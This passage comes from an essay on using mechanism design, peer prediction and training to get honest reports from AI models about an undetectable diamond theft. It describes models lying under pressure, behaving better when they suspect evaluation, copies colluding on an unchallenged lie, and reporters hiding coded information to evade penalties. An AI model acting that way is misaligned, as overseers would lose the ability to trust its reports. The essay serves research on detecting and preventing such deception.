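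Whether language models have such a preference is harder to establish, because a false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie. Richard Ren, Arunim Agarwal, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model a factual question in neutral terms, sometimes in several ways, and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave the model a reason to say something else, for example by casting it as a publicist told to protect a client. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the earlier answer, even if that answer was wrong.

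Across about 1,500 cases and 30 models, no model was clearly honest in more than half of the cases, and xAI's Grok 2 lied in roughly 63%. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The finding that larger models were more accurate but not more honest matters more to the overseer, who cannot assume that a more knowledgeable model will be more candid.

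The benchmark is also a much harder test than the theory requires. A partially honest model lies whenever it gains by lying, so it could fail every case and still be useful in Dutta and Sen's mechanism. On the neutral questions, the model is closer to indifferent between lying and telling the truth. But these questions can't test honesty, because the benchmark uses the answers to define what the model believes, so a model that told the same lie in both settings would be counted as honest.

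Training incentives can also make models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Reward can't favour a lie when the truth is rewarded exactly as much, but a model that learns to lie where lying has an advantage may also lie where it has none.

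OpenAI has tried to train honesty separately from everything else. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a second report, or confession, on whether it had followed its instructions. A grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the answer. Like the witness in Kartik and colleagues' mechanism, the model has no other reward at stake in what it reports.

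In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. Joglekar and colleagues describe the improvement from training as modest. The model often confessed to misconduct that its main answer had hidden, roughly as a partially honest model would. But the grader could compare the confession with a record of what the model had done. The overseer has no such record of an undetectable theft and can only hope that the habit of confessing carries over.

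### Whether the argument is circular

One objection is that these mechanisms assume the honesty they are meant to produce. If one of the models is honest, the overseer could ask it directly and would not need a mechanism. Dutta and Sen note that a strong enough preference for truth would make the theory of mechanism design redundant.

I would not call the argument circular, because the theorems assume very little and still offer a real gain. A partially honest case C model, asked on its own after a theft, answers "safe", because the lie saves a plan worth 2 and honesty is worth only 0.01. A majority vote among three such models can also go wrong. The same models report the theft under Dutta and Sen's rules or with a well-placed witness, because the mechanism makes the decision depend on a preference that is otherwise too weak to affect behaviour when anything is at stake. In Dutta and Sen's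 version, one partially honest model among many liars is enough.

 What the theorems can't supply is the preference itself, which has to come from how developers trained the model.

The preference must also be for reporting the true state. Kartik and colleagues' definition requires an honest agent to regard a different message as truthful in each state. A model that takes honesty to mean saying what a human would accept regards "safe" as the truthful answer in both states, so it fails the definition even if it is sincere.

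### Knowing that an honest model is present

Matsushima remarks that it is generally difficult to identify an agent who never tells white lies. The overseer can test models in ties where it knows the answer, but a model may be truthful about ordinary burglaries and indifferent to the truth about thefts that nobody could detect. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018), in *Treading a fine line*, study similar agents, who feel bound to tell the truth about only part of the state, and ask how far Dutta and Sen's theorem still holds.

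Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their test environments. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being evaluated, and their experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being evaluated.

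Using more models helps only if they differ. If each of ten models had an independent 30% chance of being partially honest, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If they all learned their behavior from the same training data, that chance could stay at 30%.

The results that need only a small probability of honesty ease this problem, because they depend on what the models expect of one another. Even if every model is selfish, their lie can fail as long as they can't rule out that one of the others is honest. But an overseer can't easily inspect those expectations either, and models that know they share a training process may have good reason to rule that out.

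A wrong guess can also remove protection the overseer already had. Under Dutta and Sen's rules, a lone dissenter gets nothing, so three case A models with no preference for honesty could all report "safe" after a theft, and none would gain by changing its report alone. Maskin's rules would have undone that lie by offering one of them "reject, plus 3". They also let an honest model say "stolen" and ask for the outcome that the others' reports already produce. An overseer that knows the models' stakes should therefore keep Maskin's offers and treat honesty as a second safeguard. If it doesn't know the stakes, it can't set the offers safely and has to rely on the group including an honest model.

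## Scoring one model's report by another's

In most of the mechanisms so far, the models all knew the same fact, or nearly so. But each model might instead have seen a different part of the evidence. For example, one might have seen the pressure sensor's log and another the record of the doors. A model that finds signs of a theft can then infer that the others are more likely to have found signs too. In **peer prediction**, the overseer uses this by rewarding each model according to how well its report predicts the others' reports. The report that gets the highest reward then depends on what the model saw, even if the model cares only about reward.

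### How a private signal changes a forecast

The idea comes from auction theory. In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that if bidders' private information is correlated, a seller can extract their entire surplus by making each bidder's payment depend on the others' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, applied similar reasoning to ratings of products and vendors.

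In the vault example, suppose thefts happen in 1 case in 10. Two models each read their own part of the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| What a model saw | Chance that the diamond is gone | Chance that the other model saw signs of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of theft | 31% | 38% |
| Nothing wrong | 3% | 22% |

Rewarding these models for agreeing would not even make honesty an equilibrium. If one model has seen signs of theft, the other probably has not, so the first would match an honest partner more often by reporting "safe".

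Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast of the other model's report. "Stolen" counts as a forecast that the other model will report "stolen" with probability 38%, and "safe" counts as a forecast that it will do so with probability 22%. The overseer scores the forecast *r* with the rule used in the audits, 1 − (*y* − *r*)², but *y* now depends on the other model's report instead of the vault's contents. Here *y* is 1 if the other model reports "stolen" and 0 if it reports "safe".

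If the other model is honest, a model that saw signs of theft expects a score of 0.763 for reporting "stolen" and 0.735 for reporting "safe". A model that saw nothing wrong expects 0.830 for "safe" and 0.802 for "stolen". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though neither model's preferences depend on the diamond. The overseer learns what each model saw but still has to combine the reports. If both models report "stolen", the chance of theft is 64%, but if only one does, it is 10%.

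But the models are also in equilibrium if both always report "safe", even when that is false. Each then earns 0.953, and a model that switched to "stolen" would earn only 0.852. Honest models earn less, 0.813 on average. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, describe this as the typical situation in peer prediction. For two possible signals, they show how to choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honesty earns strictly more than every other equilibrium. The other equilibria still exist, so this fix works only if the models end up in the one that earns the most.

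Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment by Gao and others in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The experimenters had told them what the payments were, but not that honesty was an equilibrium.

### When the overseer does not know the rates

To turn a report into a forecast, the overseer has to know how common thefts are and how accurate the models are. It doesn't know either of these for thefts that nobody can detect.

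In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose a large group of models has the same accuracy as the two above. A model that saw signs of theft expects 38% of the others to report "stolen". It also expects the group's average prediction to be only about 28%, because most of the others saw nothing wrong and will predict 22%. So it expects "stolen" to be more common than predicted, and reports it, even though it thinks this is a minority view.

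This requires a large group. Prelec also proved only that honesty scores at least as high as the other equilibria, as Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*. They prove that no mechanism can do better in every case without knowing how the signals are distributed.

If the models swap the words "safe" and "stolen" and adjust their predictions to match, the overseer receives exactly the messages that honest models would send in a mirror-image world, where thefts are as common as safe diamonds are in this one. The overseer has to give the same messages the same scores, so honest reports in each world score the same as swapped reports in the other. Honest reports therefore can't score strictly higher than swapped ones in both worlds.

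At best, honesty ties with the swaps and beats everything else. Kong and Schoenebeck come close with a mechanism that rewards each agent for agreeing with others but lowers everyone's reward when the group agrees too much. Honesty then earns strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy, except the swaps. They consider swaps unnatural because agents would need extreme coordination to settle on one. An overseer who knows only that thefts are rare could also notice a swap, because the models would call most diamonds stolen.

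### A scoring rule for any types with different beliefs

Proposition 7 of Bergemann and colleagues is a general version for AI agents, which they present as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean. An agent's type now includes its beliefs about the other agents as well as its preferences and abilities. Write *βᵢ*[*tᵢ*] for the probabilities that model *i*, if its type is *tᵢ*, assigns to the other models' possible types. The **separation condition** requires that these beliefs differ for any two types the model might have:

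*βᵢ*[*tᵢ*] ≠ *βᵢ*[*t*′*ᵢ*] whenever *tᵢ* ≠ *t*′*ᵢ*

The condition can separate a case A model with a safe diamond from a case B model with a stolen one, even though they have identical preferences. The two models expect the other models to have seen different things, and a score can depend on that.

Each model reports a type. Let *b* be the beliefs that go with the reported type, and *b*(others) the probability that *b* assigns to what the other models actually report. The model's score is

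Λ × (2*b*(others) − ‖*b*‖²)

where ‖*b*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in *b*, and Λ is a scale that the designer chooses. If the others are honest and the model's true beliefs are *q*, its expected score is

Λ × (‖*q*‖² − ‖*q* − *b*‖²)

This is highest when *b* equals *q*. A false report lowers it by Λ times the squared distance between the two sets of beliefs, and the separation condition ensures that this distance is never zero.

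The models in this framework also take actions, so the designer tells each model which action to take. The designer then subtracts from the score the utility that a model of the reported type would get from the prescribed actions, so that an honest model neither gains nor loses from them. The designer also gives a reward of minus infinity for any action outside the plan, so that no model deviates from it.

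We must still rule out false reports. A model that misreports its type has the wrong utility subtracted, and might gain from this. Let *M* be the most it could gain and *δ* the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types. A model that lies then gains at most *M* − Λ*δ* overall, so honesty is optimal if Λ is at least *M*/*δ*. The proof needs only two agents and finitely many types, and it covers any rule whose actions the agents can carry out.

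In general, the subtracted utility can depend on the true state, which the overseer never observes. But the overseer makes the decision itself, so it can omit the subtraction and choose Λ large enough to outweigh any stake the models have in the plan. It needs to know only how much they could have at stake, not whether they gain or lose from a theft. With the two 80% accurate models above, *δ* is about 0.057, so outweighing a stake of 2 requires a Λ of about 35.

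For this to work, the overseer has to know the function *β*, which describes what every possible type of model expects of the others. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that rewards are free and have no upper limit. If two types have nearly the same beliefs, *δ* is very small, so Λ has to be very large.

### Two signals, worked through

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two agents and two signals, H and L. In the vault, H could stand for "nothing wrong" and L for "signs of tampering". The diamond is safe with probability one half, in which case both models see H. If it is gone, exactly one model, chosen at random, sees L. The overseer wants to keep the plan only if both models saw H, while both models want to keep it either way.

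A model that sees H thinks the other saw H with probability 2/3. A model that sees L knows that the other saw H. Applying the formula gives these scores, in units of Λ:

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Report H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Report L** | 1 | −1 |

If the other model is honest, the expected scores are:

| | Report H | Report L |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw H** | 5/9 | 1/3 |
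| **Saw L** | 7/9 | 1 |

A truthful report earns a model 2/9 more than a false one, whichever signal it saw. Subtracting the utility cancels the model's incentive to keep the plan, so both models report honestly and the overseer is right every time. A model sees H three quarters of the time, so honesty earns it ¾ × 5/9 + ¼ × 1 = 2/3 on average.

Suppose model 1 always reports L and model 2 always reports H, whatever they see. Since model 2 always reports H, model 1 earns 1 by reporting L and would earn 7/9 by reporting H. Since model 1 always reports L, model 2 earns 1/9 by reporting H and would earn −1 by reporting L. Neither gains by changing its report, so this is also an equilibrium. The overseer receives one L and one H every time and rejects every plan, including the half that are good. Together the models earn less than under honesty, but model 1 earns 1 instead of 2/3, so it has no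 incentive to return to honest reporting.

It is also an equilibrium for both models to report H at random with probability 5/6. Each model then earns 2/3, the same as under honesty, and the overseer keeps about 69% of plans whether or not the diamond is there. Proposition 7 is therefore a partial implementation result.

A different score would not remove the problem. Suppose the models care only about reward, and the mechanism has finitely many messages and rewards that depend only on those messages. Without the signals, this is an ordinary game, so it has a Nash equilibrium, possibly with randomisation. If the models play that equilibrium whatever they have seen, none of them can gain by using its signal, since the signal affects neither the rewards nor what the others send. The coupled rewards described earlier avoided this only because those agents had their own reasons to stay near the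 true state.

### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction for language models is also difficult because answers are often long texts, and nobody can write down a table of probabilities for them. In *Implementability of Information Elicitation Mechanisms with Pre-Trained Language Models*, Robertson, Cha and colleagues (2024) used a language model to estimate how much information two texts share. Their score consistently ranked original peer reviews above manipulated ones.

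Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turned this kind of estimate into a way to evaluate and train models. The models that answer questions are the participants, and separate models, called experts, supply the probabilities. For each question, the algorithm goes through every pair of participants and every expert:

1. One participant is the source and another is the target.
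2. The expert estimates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's answer.
3. The expert estimates it again after seeing the source's answer.
4. The source's score goes up by log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the source gains log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses about 0.7. To help with the estimates, the prompt also shows the expert earlier questions with both participants' answers. The experts can also earn a score for accurate probabilities, though the experiments didn't use this score.

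The score is based on the idea that knowledgeable answers help predict ignorant ones more than the other way round. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a **common prior**, meaning that before anyone sees its own answer, they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. Under this assumption, reporting honest answers and probabilities is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. In the honest equilibrium, a source's expected score for each target is the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Distorting an answer can't add information about the other participant's answer, so it can't raise this score.

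This is a better guarantee than in the two-signal example, where one model scored higher by ignoring its signal. Constant answers carry no information, so they score zero. But swapping "safe" and "stolen" preserves all the information, so it scores the same as honest reporting, as Kong and Schoenebeck would predict.

The common prior is hard to believe in when models have different training data. The second theorem replaces it with the assumption that every participant's and expert's prior is an independent draw from one population of priors. It also limits how strongly answers can depend on each other within a prior (*I*₀) and how far probabilities can differ between priors (*L*₀). Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no model can gain more than *ε* by lying, with probability 1 − *δ*, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

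(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*)

where |*A*| is the number of possible answers and *δ* is now a small probability of failure. With two answers, *I*₀ = *L*₀ = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, this comes to about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. The bound is sufficient and smaller groups may well do, but the theorem doesn't cover groups of the size in the experiments, which often had four participants and one expert. Models that share training data are also not independent draws.

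### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 domains, using models that had between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. They used the correct answers only to check the results.

For the training test, they first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge model's ratings of each answer worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

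The four participants that produced the scores were copies of the original Llama model, and only one had instructions to deceive. The test therefore shows that a weak expert can identify a liar among mostly honest models, and that a deceptive model can learn from the result. It provides no evidence about a group in which every model lies.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues compared how well scores from each method separated honest from deceptive answers. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well when the size difference was more than 100 times, and it generally worked better when the expert was weaker relative to the participants. The proposed explanation is that a capable expert can already predict the target's answer without the source. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps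 it more and a dishonest one hurts it more.

This would greatly help an overseer weaker than the models, but the pattern is irregular. When the participants were 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert from that family scored the honest version above the deceptive one on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%. In a separate test on whether answers were correct, a 7-billion-parameter expert's scores had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with +0.24 for a judge model of the same size. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers, but the overseer has no such questions for undetectable thefts.

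How closely average scores tracked accuracy also depended on the subject. The correlation was strong in mathematics (0.80), biology and physics, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Whether a particular diamond is still in its vault is arguably closer to a question of knowledge than to a mathematics problem, though working it out from sensor data also takes reasoning.

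Most of the deceptive models in these tests lied because a prompt told them to. Qiu and colleagues also used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, and again found that weaker experts did better.

### When the liars are in the majority

The theorems show that a single model can't gain by lying while the others are honest. They don't cover several models lying together, which Qiu and colleagues call a challenging problem that needs more research. Appendix B of their paper gives first results from groups of four Llama models with one, two or three liars.

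With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher than the liars when there was one liar, but lower when there were two or three. An overseer who trained on these scores would have rewarded deception once half the group was deceptive.

A 360-million-parameter expert did better. The honest models still scored higher than the deceptive ones when two models were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues also measured how a model's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception while the others kept their answers. Overall, honesty scored higher on this measure for every mix of honest and deceptive models. This comparison is more relevant to an equilibrium, and to training that changes one model at a time.

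Further tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, or with participants from different model families, gave similar results, so a bias toward answers that resemble the majority's can't fully explain how the method performs. But the deceptive models in these experiments were only told to give false and convincing answers, so they had no reason to agree on the *same* false answer, whereas models that earn reward by predicting each other would have a reason to do so.

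### Markets without an outside result

A prediction market also rewards traders for information that others lack, and the event normally settles the bets. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a market between language models in which nothing outside the market settles them. One copy of a model acts as market maker and estimates the probability that a claim is true. A second copy, the trader, writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible. The market maker revises its estimate, and they repeat this until three estimates in a row lie within 0.2 of each other or the market maker has given ten.

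The trader's success therefore depends on the market maker's own later estimate. It succeeds by being persuasive, whether or not its argument is true.

Final answers were still more accurate than first answers for many models. Qwen3 models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. GPT and Llama models gained less, and the two open-weight GPT models became less accurate on four of the five benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from the market maker having a second chance to reason, because the comparison is with its first answer. Gho and colleagues assume that both copies take part in good faith and did not test a trader whose goal was to make the market maker answer incorrectly.

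*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses a later participant's report to settle the market, so an earlier participant earns reward by predicting what the later one will conclude. It is still an equilibrium for all participants to ignore their information and give the same report, but each then earns zero, which is less than honest reporting earns.

### When every model knows the same fact

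Peer prediction was meant for agents who each know something different. If both models know exactly what happened to the diamond, each is certain of what the other knows, and the quadratic score reduces to 1 for matching reports and −1 for differing reports, again in units of Λ. This is the game of rewarding two models for agreeing, with a harsher penalty, so a shared lie earns as much as the truth. The separation between the two types, as measured in Proposition 7, is as large as it can be, so a model loses a great deal if it lies while the other tells the truth, and just as much if it tells the truth while the other lies.

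The score that Qiu and colleagues use handles constant reports better, because such reports carry no information, but it has a similar weakness. Their theorem covers only lies that a model forms by altering its own honest answer. Models that know everything about a plan could instead base their reports on something else they all know, such as what a human would conclude from the footage. Suppose thefts happen in 1 case in 100 and both models always know about them. If the models report honestly, each scores about 0.06 per question, because a report that is nearly always "safe" carries little information. If they instead say "stolen" whenever a plan has some irrelevant feature found in half of all plans, each scores about 0.69. This works only if the expert can't detect the feature, and a weak expert will miss many features that the models can see.

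An overseer could reduce this risk by dividing the evidence. If one model is given only the pressure log and the other only the door log, they share much less information they could use to coordinate. A theft that left traces in both logs would be one of the few things that could help either model predict the other's report. Maintenance visits would be another, so the overseer would still have to work out what the shared information was about. A theft that leaves no trace in any log gives the models nothing to report. The only sign of it may be in the predictor's own computation, and models that can read that computation all have the same evidence.

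## Shared lies and what training selects

Models that can all read the predictor's computation have the same evidence about a theft, but whether they report the theft depends on their preferences. Implementation theory takes preferences as given because it was developed for people, who already have their own when they enter a mechanism. But a model's preferences come from training, and the mechanism's rewards may be part of that training.

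The case A model chooses between "keep" and "reject, plus 2". When the diamond is safe, it turns down the reward of 2 because keeping the plan is worth 3 to it. But a training update uses only the reward, not the value the model places on the plan. Since "keep" gets a reward of 0 even when it is the right choice, training on these rewards reinforces "reject, plus 2" in both states.

The staged mechanism for case B has the same weakness. A challenged model 1 chooses between "reject", which gives a total reward of −10, and "keep, minus 2", which gives −12. Training favours "reject" whether or not the diamond is there. Once model 1 always picks it, no challenge to a report of "safe" can succeed, and model 1 can report "safe" every time.

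Training on the payments therefore weakens the preferences that the test pairs depend on. An overseer could run the mechanism without this training, but the models would then need some other reason to care about the payments. Mechanisms based on hard evidence are safer in this respect, because a model that cares only about reward still shows the log entry to avoid a charge of 0.1.

### Which reporter training finds

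A direct translator and a human simulator earn the same reward on correct human labels, so something else must determine which one training produces, perhaps a tendency to find simple solutions. Christiano and colleagues first suggest that such a tendency might favour the translator, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor.

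However, the translator's rule gets longer as the predictor gets more complicated. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is short if the predictor represents solid bodies, but much longer if it represents molecules, atoms or fields. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human's way of thinking, so it could be simpler than the translator when the predictor is large enough.

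Rewarding speed doesn't guarantee that training selects the translator either. The translator can save work by reusing conclusions the predictor has already reached, but this only helps if the training questions are hard enough that a human simulator would need a lot of extra inference to answer them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describe a contest for solutions to the vault problem, include a proposal to keep reporters honest by training them for a series of gradually more powerful predictors. Translation is probably simplest for the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small change. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different way of predicting. An honest reporter then has to learn a new translation, and simulating the human for that part may be easier. The reporter could then be truthful about burglaries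 the predictor represents in the old way, but say what a human would believe about burglaries the predictor represents in the new way.

These are descriptions of what could happen, and they don't tell us how often it would.

### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this worry into theorems. They model training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are facts, decisions and rewards and whose arrows show what affects what. In the vault example, let *Y* be whether the diamond is safe or stolen, *D* the reporter's answer and *E* the evaluator's verdict. The reporter observes information *x* and receives a reward of 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can't observe *Y*, so its verdict is a best guess.

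An agent is **robustly capable** on a set of situations if it follows an optimal policy for every distribution in that set. It is **honest** if it always gives the answer it considers most likely. An **evaluation simulator** gives the answer the evaluator believes, so it is a human simulator when the evaluator is human.

**Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

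A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

argmax Pr(*E* = *y* | *x*) ≠ argmax Pr(*Y* = *y* | *x*)

For example, the evaluator might always be fooled by a certain kind of looped footage that the reporter can recognise. The reporter is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict, so its optimal answer is "safe". The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The reporter therefore says "safe" even though it believes "stolen". Mistakes that the reporter can't predict need not have this effect, because the truth may still be its best guess at the verdict.

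**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose that training rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, that the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, and that training does not favor one agent over another when both are robustly capable on the training situations. Then training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. As long as the evaluator is always right, both goals have the same optimal policies. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training, and a training process that doesn't favor one optimal policy over another may produce it. Outside training, the agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general lemma about any two goals that agree in the training situations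 and differ elsewhere.

Together, the theorems leave an overseer who relies on human labels with two bad options. If the training data include thefts that predictably fool the evaluator, a capable reporter is certain to learn the evaluator's errors. If the overseer removes those cases, the labels still don't rule out a reporter that would make the same errors.

Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent isn't wrong about what it observes. Theorem 5.1 also inherits these conditions from Richens and Everitt: there is a single decision and a single reward, the best policy depends on the environment, and the answer may affect the reward only directly. The result holds for "almost all" environments that meet these conditions. It would not cover a reporter whose answer affects its reward by changing something in the vault.

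The "may" in Theorem 5.2 follows rather directly from the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues define training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based only on behaviour, but does not establish how likely a human simulator is. If a developer found that training reliably favours translators, the premise of indifference would be false.

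### Whether a mechanism changes the result

A mechanism can break the indifference if it gives truthful answers strictly more reward during training. Suppose a diamond is stolen in a way that would convince any human it was safe, but a second model can show the overseer an odd log entry that points to the theft. A human simulator is penalized for answering "safe", while a direct translator answers "stolen" and avoids the penalty, so the human simulator is no longer optimal on the training cases.

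In the terms of Theorem 5.2, the evaluator is now the whole mechanism, including the other models' messages, and it is right in cases where a human alone would be wrong. This is an improvement, but it requires that thefts of this kind occur in training and that something in the mechanism, such as evidence or another model's existing preferences, responds to them. If the models care only about reward and have no evidence, they play the same game in both states, and the mechanism adds nothing to the human's labels.

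The lemma behind Theorem 5.2 also applies to the new evaluator. A reporter that outputs "stolen" whenever another model could show a log entry would do perfectly in training, but would output "safe" after a theft that leaves no entry. The Alignment Research Center found the same flaw in proposals to train on a series of increasingly careful human judgments in the hope that the reporter would generalise to reporting the truth. The reporter might instead learn to simulate a judge somewhat better than any in the series, who could still miss some kinds of tampering.

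The overseer could keep the mechanism running after training, so that the truth is also the model's best answer in new cases. Friedl and colleagues regard this as a different problem. An auctioneer learns what an object is worth to a bidder by handing over the object, whereas they want a model that a person can ask without rewarding the answer. For the vault, the overseer might be willing to reward the model each time. But a model whose training has ended gets no further updates, so the rewards affect its answers only if training has made it seek them. If training continues, the update for a false report comes after the overseer has acted on the report. In both cases, whether the model reports the first undetectable theft truthfully depends on how it generalises from its training.

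### When every other model simulates the human

Adding more reporters can make matters worse if their rewards depend on one another. Suppose reporters are rewarded for agreeing, and all but one are human simulators. If that one truthfully reports an undetectable theft, it contradicts the others and loses its reward, so its best reply is to simulate the human too.

The score that Qiu and colleagues use, which rewards an answer for making another model's answer easier to predict, leads to the same best reply. Suppose 1 case in 10 is an obvious theft and 1 in 100 is an undetectable one. Model 2 reports what a human would believe. Once the expert that supplies the probabilities has learned how both models behave, model 1's average score depends on the kind of reporter it is:

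| Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1's average score |
|---|---|---|
| human simulator | human simulator | 0.325 |
| direct translator | human simulator | 0.292 |
| direct translator | direct translator | 0.347 |

The average understates the penalty for telling the truth in the cases that matter. After an undetectable theft, a translator's report of "stolen" lowers the expert's probability that model 2 will say "safe" from 90% to 9%, which reduces model 1's score by about 2.3. A simulator's report of "safe" would have raised it by 0.1. Both models would score higher if both were translators, but neither can reach that higher score by changing alone.

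Training can reach either of the two equilibria, depending on where it starts. When models are rewarded for agreement, telling the truth about an undetectable theft earns a higher expected reward only if the other model tells the truth more than half the time. The models start with habits from earlier training, and human labels could not have taught them to report these thefts. If most of them start as human simulators, rewarding agreement will turn the rest into human simulators too.

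The Alignment Research Center considered a related proposal to train many reporters separately and select the ones that agree. This can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. Even then, if training favours particular human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour the simulators over the direct translators.

Keeping the models' messages apart doesn't prevent this lie, because each can simulate the human without consulting the others.

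### Penalties based on how the reporter works

Since good behaviour in training can't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues also looked for differences in how they work. One proposal relies on a direct translator being specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's model are equal. That test would be meaningless in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A human simulator only needs the video, so it works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The overseer could therefore add a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with.

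A human simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor. It checks that it is attached to that predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't, so it works with no other. This takes little extra computation. It also takes few extra parameters if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics with a few laws and a vast number of atoms might be. Christiano and colleagues still think the penalty is promising when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say is apparently the typical case.

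Two contest entries tried to close the loophole by also penalising any reporter that is easy to adapt to many predictors. The counterexample is an obfuscated reporter, whose workings are so scrambled that adapting it would be as hard as training a human simulator from scratch.

Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that are useful to a second AI, which might use them to guess the predictor's internal activations, predict later observations or defend the sensors. A human simulator's answers contain no information about the vault beyond what the footage shows, so they should be less useful than a translator's.

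But the reporter could hide information in its answers. The simplest way is to encode activations in its choice of synonyms. The overseer can prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that the reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A cleverer reporter would choose among all the stories that fit the footage and use the details that the footage leaves open as its code. To take an extreme example, the footage leaves open what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The overseer can avoid asking irrelevant questions like that, but footage that looks normal also leaves open whether someone tampered with the camera. The reporter might then answer "stolen" as part of its code, regardless of where the diamond is.

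The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this last counterexample defeated, because that counterexample depends on the additional pessimistic assumption that such a code takes little enough computation. In ordinary training, a direct translator might be much easier to find.

### Copies that change together

Nash equilibrium considers one model changing its message while the others keep theirs. Copies of a single model share their weights, so one training update changes them all. Here are the payoffs if both players in the staged mechanism are copies of a case B model and the diamond is gone:

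| What the copies do | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth, no challenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie, then challenge the lie | −9 | 13 | 4 |
| Lie, no challenge | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Model 2 gains by challenging a lie, but the pair's total payoff is highest when the lie goes unchallenged. Model 1's fine and model 2's reward cancel out, so raising both to 1,000 would not change the total. If training favours a higher total payoff for the copies, it will favour the unchallenged lie. This is not inevitable even when the copies share weights, because the overseer can tell each copy its role and reward each role separately. The model can then learn to challenge as model 2 what it would say as model 1. But copies that reason about their situation may notice that they tend to reach the same conclusions, and choose what is best for the pair.

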